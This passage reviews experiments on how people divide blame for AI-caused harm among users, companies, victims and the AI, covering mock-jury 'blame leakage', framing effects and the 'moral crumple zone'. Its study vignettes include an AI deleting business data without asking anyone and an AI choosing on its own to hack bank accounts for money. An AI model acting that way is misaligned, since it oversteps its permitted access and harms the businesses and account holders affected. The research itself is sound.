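In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One wrote that the AI had deleted business data without checking with anyone, and gave it 65% of the fault and the company none. Another thought the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Blaming the AI was only weakly correlated with how far participants thought their everyday AI systems could plan (0.12) or feel (0.11). Joo found a stronger link, perhaps because Joo had asked about the AI in the case itself.

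In one case, an author emailed his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploaded it to an AI system to get feedback. The company trained its AI on uploads by default, strangers later got the AI to reproduce long excerpts, and the publisher cancelled a $100,000 deal. Three participants gave the same answer in the first round but different answers in the second. The last column shows what the author could recover if the court deducted his own share of the fault.

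| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Participant A moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Participant B divided them among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. Those shares totaled 85 points, so this is the same as dividing each by 0.85. Participant C added 15 points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's, and took 10 from the company's.

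Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the company should take the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. By this measure, 8 points leaked in B's answer and 25 in C's. The proportional measure takes B's method as the standard, so nothing leaked in B's answer and about 17 points did in C's.

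Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage: 31 to the user, 23 to the victim and 17 to both. Only 26 of 95 (27%) showed proportional leakage, which can't be calculated for the two answers that had given the AI all the fault. Most of the gap comes from people like B, who did not change how they saw the three parties relative to one another. The 73% is therefore alarming only if you already think a company should answer for everything its AI does. The 27% is better evidence that some people shift blame towards individuals once they can no longer blame the AI.

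Even that figure may be too high because no comparison group answered twice without the new information, and some participants might have changed their answers anyway. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from two cases in which the researchers had given the company no part in causing the harm. In those cases, jurors had good reason not to shift the AI's share of the blame to the company.

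The division of blame can greatly affect how much the victim receives. If each defendant pays only its own share and the user has no money, the author gets $55,000 under A's verdict and $30,000 under C's.

In the third round, a third of the participants learned rules under which payments change gradually with fault. The others learned a rule with a threshold, such as one that gives victims nothing if they bear at least half the fault. Participants rarely changed their findings to get around a threshold. Of 258 answers, 10 crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not heard of it. One person who crossed a threshold raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, the point at which it could owe the whole award. This person assumed that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the case. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%.

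Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI, so that a victim could collect the whole award from the company. This would help victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves, because the court would still reduce the award by their share of the blame.

Participants were better at ranking the parties than at choosing percentages. When they thought one party had a greater duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% expected by chance. But when two parties were alike in these respects, their shares of the fault were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% expected by chance.

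### When the AI chooses the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI decided for itself. In the three versions in the table below, the AI hacked bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who decided what | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
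| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People mostly blamed the user when the user deliberately misused the AI, and the AI when it chose the means itself. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. But people judged a human more harshly for the same choice. When the roles were reversed, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack, blame averaged 94 for the person and about 25 for the AI.

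Participants blamed the user less when a careless developer was mentioned, but they blamed the AI about as much. The drop in the user's blame was clearest when the AI had chosen to hack, although in that version the user had also left the AI unsupervised, which made the user look worse. Participants did not have to divide a fixed total of blame, so blaming the developer did not require them to blame the user less. Residents might similarly blame the housing employee more if news reports never mention the companies behind the assistant.

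People can blame an AI even when it only gives advice. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described a driver with an AI assistant that warned of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been switched on than if it had been off, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. With a warning device that the researchers did not call AI, neither difference was significant. The driver's rating still differed by 17 points, so the two devices contrast more clearly in their own ratings than in the driver's. Participants apparently held the AI assistant responsible even though they regarded both devices as tools.

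### Does wording matter?

Companies often write about their assistants as if they were people, and critics worry that this diverts blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested this on 122 students. In their case, "Dr. A.I." recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital and one dies. One version described the AI as an agent that "made an error". The other treated it more like an instrument the company had created.

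Petersen and Almor conclude that students held the company less responsible when the AI was described as an agent rather than an instrument. They base this on a statistical model that accounts for students' experience with AI. The conclusion is shaky because the unadjusted averages differ slightly in the opposite direction, with the company rated 72 out of 100 when the AI was the agent and 69 when it was an instrument. Overall, the students held the company most responsible (71), then the AI (49), then the patients who had followed the advice (42), so they did not excuse over-reliance.

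In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment in which humanlike language about AI had little or no effect on whom people held responsible. The 815 participants read several pages about AI, written with or without such language. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility in a series of cases. In one case, which closely resembles the rent-control briefing, a city employee puts an AI's inaccurate summary of public feedback into a briefing, and the city spends money on the wrong repairs. Hou and colleagues averaged the rankings over six cases, so their result doesn't show whom people blamed in this one.

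Another group read alarming articles about AI, which made them more pessimistic about its effect on society but barely changed how they ranked users and developers. Views about responsibility may therefore be hard to change with any short reading. Joo's treatment, which gave an AI a dog and a hobby, was also much stronger than changing a few verbs.

### Users who publish what an AI wrote

The housing employee passed on an answer under her own name. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) studied a similar act in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. A character, Robin, quickly skims a blog post and publishes it. In different versions, Robin wrote the post by hand, had an ordinary language model write it, or used a model trained further on Robin's own writing, and the post is full of either useful information or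 harmful disinformation.

Using AI did not reduce how much participants blamed Robin for the disinformation. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." In the United States and China, blame was about the same with and without AI. In Britain, it was 11 to 13 points higher with AI on a 100-point scale. A programming error left no usable comparison for Singapore.

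Credit followed a different pattern from blame. Robin received less credit for the useful post when using an ordinary model than when writing by hand, by 12 points in China, 19 in Britain and 25 in the United States. When Robin used the model trained on Robin's own writing, credit was not significantly lower than for writing by hand.

These results seem to conflict with the driving experiment, in which an AI assistant reduced the driver's responsibility. One likely reason is that Robin could have read the post properly however it was produced, while a driver has to react within seconds. The employee also had time to read, though she was more careful than Robin because she checked two figures. Participants rated only Robin, so the study can't show how much they would have blamed the company behind the model.

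People who admit to using AI can expect less credit for good work and no less blame for bad work. Earp and colleagues note that this could discourage people from admitting it. The employee would have helped the council by saying that her outline came from an assistant, but she might reasonably have feared that doing so would count against her.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human protects the system and the people who built it. If this happened in the rent-control case, the employee would take the blame for a slant that arose in training or in the deployer's instructions.

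Liu and Li (2026), *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, is the experiment closest to a direct test. Three hundred young adults read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information, an error of emphasis that resembles bias. In one version, the AI only searched and organised documents. In another, it drafted a recommendation that a human reviewer could inspect and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. Across these versions, the responsibility participants assigned to the reviewer fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the responsibility they assigned to the AI rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8.

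The reviewer received less blame as control passed to the AI, as also happened when Carro and Lagnado let the AI choose the means. This contradicts a strong version of the crumple-zone idea, which predicts that the reviewer would keep most of the blame. Still, a reviewer with hardly any real role was given a blame rating near the middle of the scale. Participants had no company to blame. The three versions also changed the AI's abilities and the reviewer's powers together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

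The mock jury gives the idea more support. Some participants moved the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim, the individuals nearest to the harm, although most gave them no more than would keep the parties' shares in proportion. The crumple zone therefore seems to depend on the circumstances. People blame the nearest human less when they know how little that person controlled and can blame someone or something else. Experimenters give participants this information, but after a real failure the companies may hold most of it, while everyone can see whose name is on the briefing.

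### Juries, voters and slanted answers

Most of these cases involve an obvious harm, such as a theft, a crash or a death. A few are closer to slant, such as the hidden news and the neglected mitigating information, but none involves an answer that misleads through true statements alone. People who read the rent-control briefing would have to agree that something had gone wrong before blaming anyone. A landlord might find it fair and blame nobody. No experiment shows whether a tenant who thought it was slanted would blame the employee, the vendor or the council.

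The participants were not typical either. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with a university degree, and Petersen and Almor's students had little experience with AI. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. No participant deliberated with other jurors or heard a lawyer argue.

Even a perfect survey would show only whom people blame, and people can be wrong about who deserves it. A user does not seem to deserve less blame just because a survey story also mentions a careless developer. Many people also blame the AI, which can neither pay the victim nor undo what it did. Blaming it may satisfy them without helping the victim.

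Such judgments can still decide who pays. Nguyen and colleagues cite Eli Best and John Donohue's study of real verdicts, in which juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% where that would have left the victim with nothing. This can't prove that the rule influenced the jurors, but it suggests that real juries may adjust their findings more than the mock jurors did. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research by Valerie Hans in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but were suspicious of injured people who sued. A developer might therefore face a strict jury, and so might a user who had not checked an answer.

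Blame also matters outside court. Joo recounts how Stanford's medical centre distributed its first COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians were on the list, which included some administrators and people working from home. The leadership apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. At least 100 residents protested. Some chanted that the algorithm "sucks", but others held signs saying that they didn't trust "them". Council members who blamed the city's assistant for a one-sided debate might get a similar response, since voters can remove them from office but can't do anything to the assistant.
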